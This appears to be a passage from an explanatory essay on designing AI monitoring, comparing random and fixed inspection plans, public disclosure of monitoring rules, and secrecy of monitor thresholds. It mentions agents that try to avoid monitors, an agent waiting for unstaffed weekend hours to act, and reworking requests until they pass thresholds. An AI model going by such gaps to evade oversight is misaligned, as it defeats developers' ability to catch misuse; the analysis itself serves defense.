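The expected loss is then 1.2, whichever channel the misuser picks. No plan can guarantee a lower expected loss, because a misuser who chooses the first channel 40% of the time and the second 60% of the time causes an expected loss of 1.2 whatever the developer does. If inspections catch only half the misuse they examine, the best probability of inspecting the first channel rises to 80% and the expected loss rises to 1.8.

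Random inspection does worse than fixed priorities when the threat doesn't adapt. If a fault is equally likely to appear in either channel, always inspecting the first leaves an expected loss of 1, while the 60:40 plan leaves 1.2. The developer should therefore keep using fixed priorities for agents that lose track of their work or delete the wrong folder, and use more randomness when monitoring for people seeking weapons. Mode C needs some of both, since only some break-ins would come from agents trying to avoid the monitor.

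Publishing the 60:40 plan would do no harm, because a misuser who knows the odds can't use them to cause a larger expected loss as long as the developer keeps each draw secret. But a fixed plan such as "always inspect the first channel" works perfectly only against someone who doesn't know about it and goes for the larger harm, and the loss rises to 2 as soon as they find out. Misusers can learn the plan by trial and error or from a leak, and models may read published rules in their training data. Developers should choose a plan that would still work if it became public, and treat its secrecy as extra protection.

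By this reasoning, OpenAI did little to help misusers by revealing that it sends a random 5% of the activity its probes don't flag for further examination. Someone who always gets past the probes has a 5% chance of being examined further in one session, but a more than 99% chance of being examined at least once over 100 sessions. Knowing that some alerts page staff only during working hours would help a misuser more, because an agent could wait until Friday evening to act. Staffing some nights and weekends at random would be a better defense than hiding the timetable.

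Exact thresholds and the instructions given to monitors are a harder case, because people could use them to rework a request until it passes. Developers have good reason to keep these from the public, but outside auditors and regulators need to see them, because otherwise nobody can tell a well-designed secret monitor from a poor one. SB 53 already allows some secrecy, because the state's emergency office must omit from its reports to the legislature and governor anything that would compromise public safety or a developer's cybersecurity, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.
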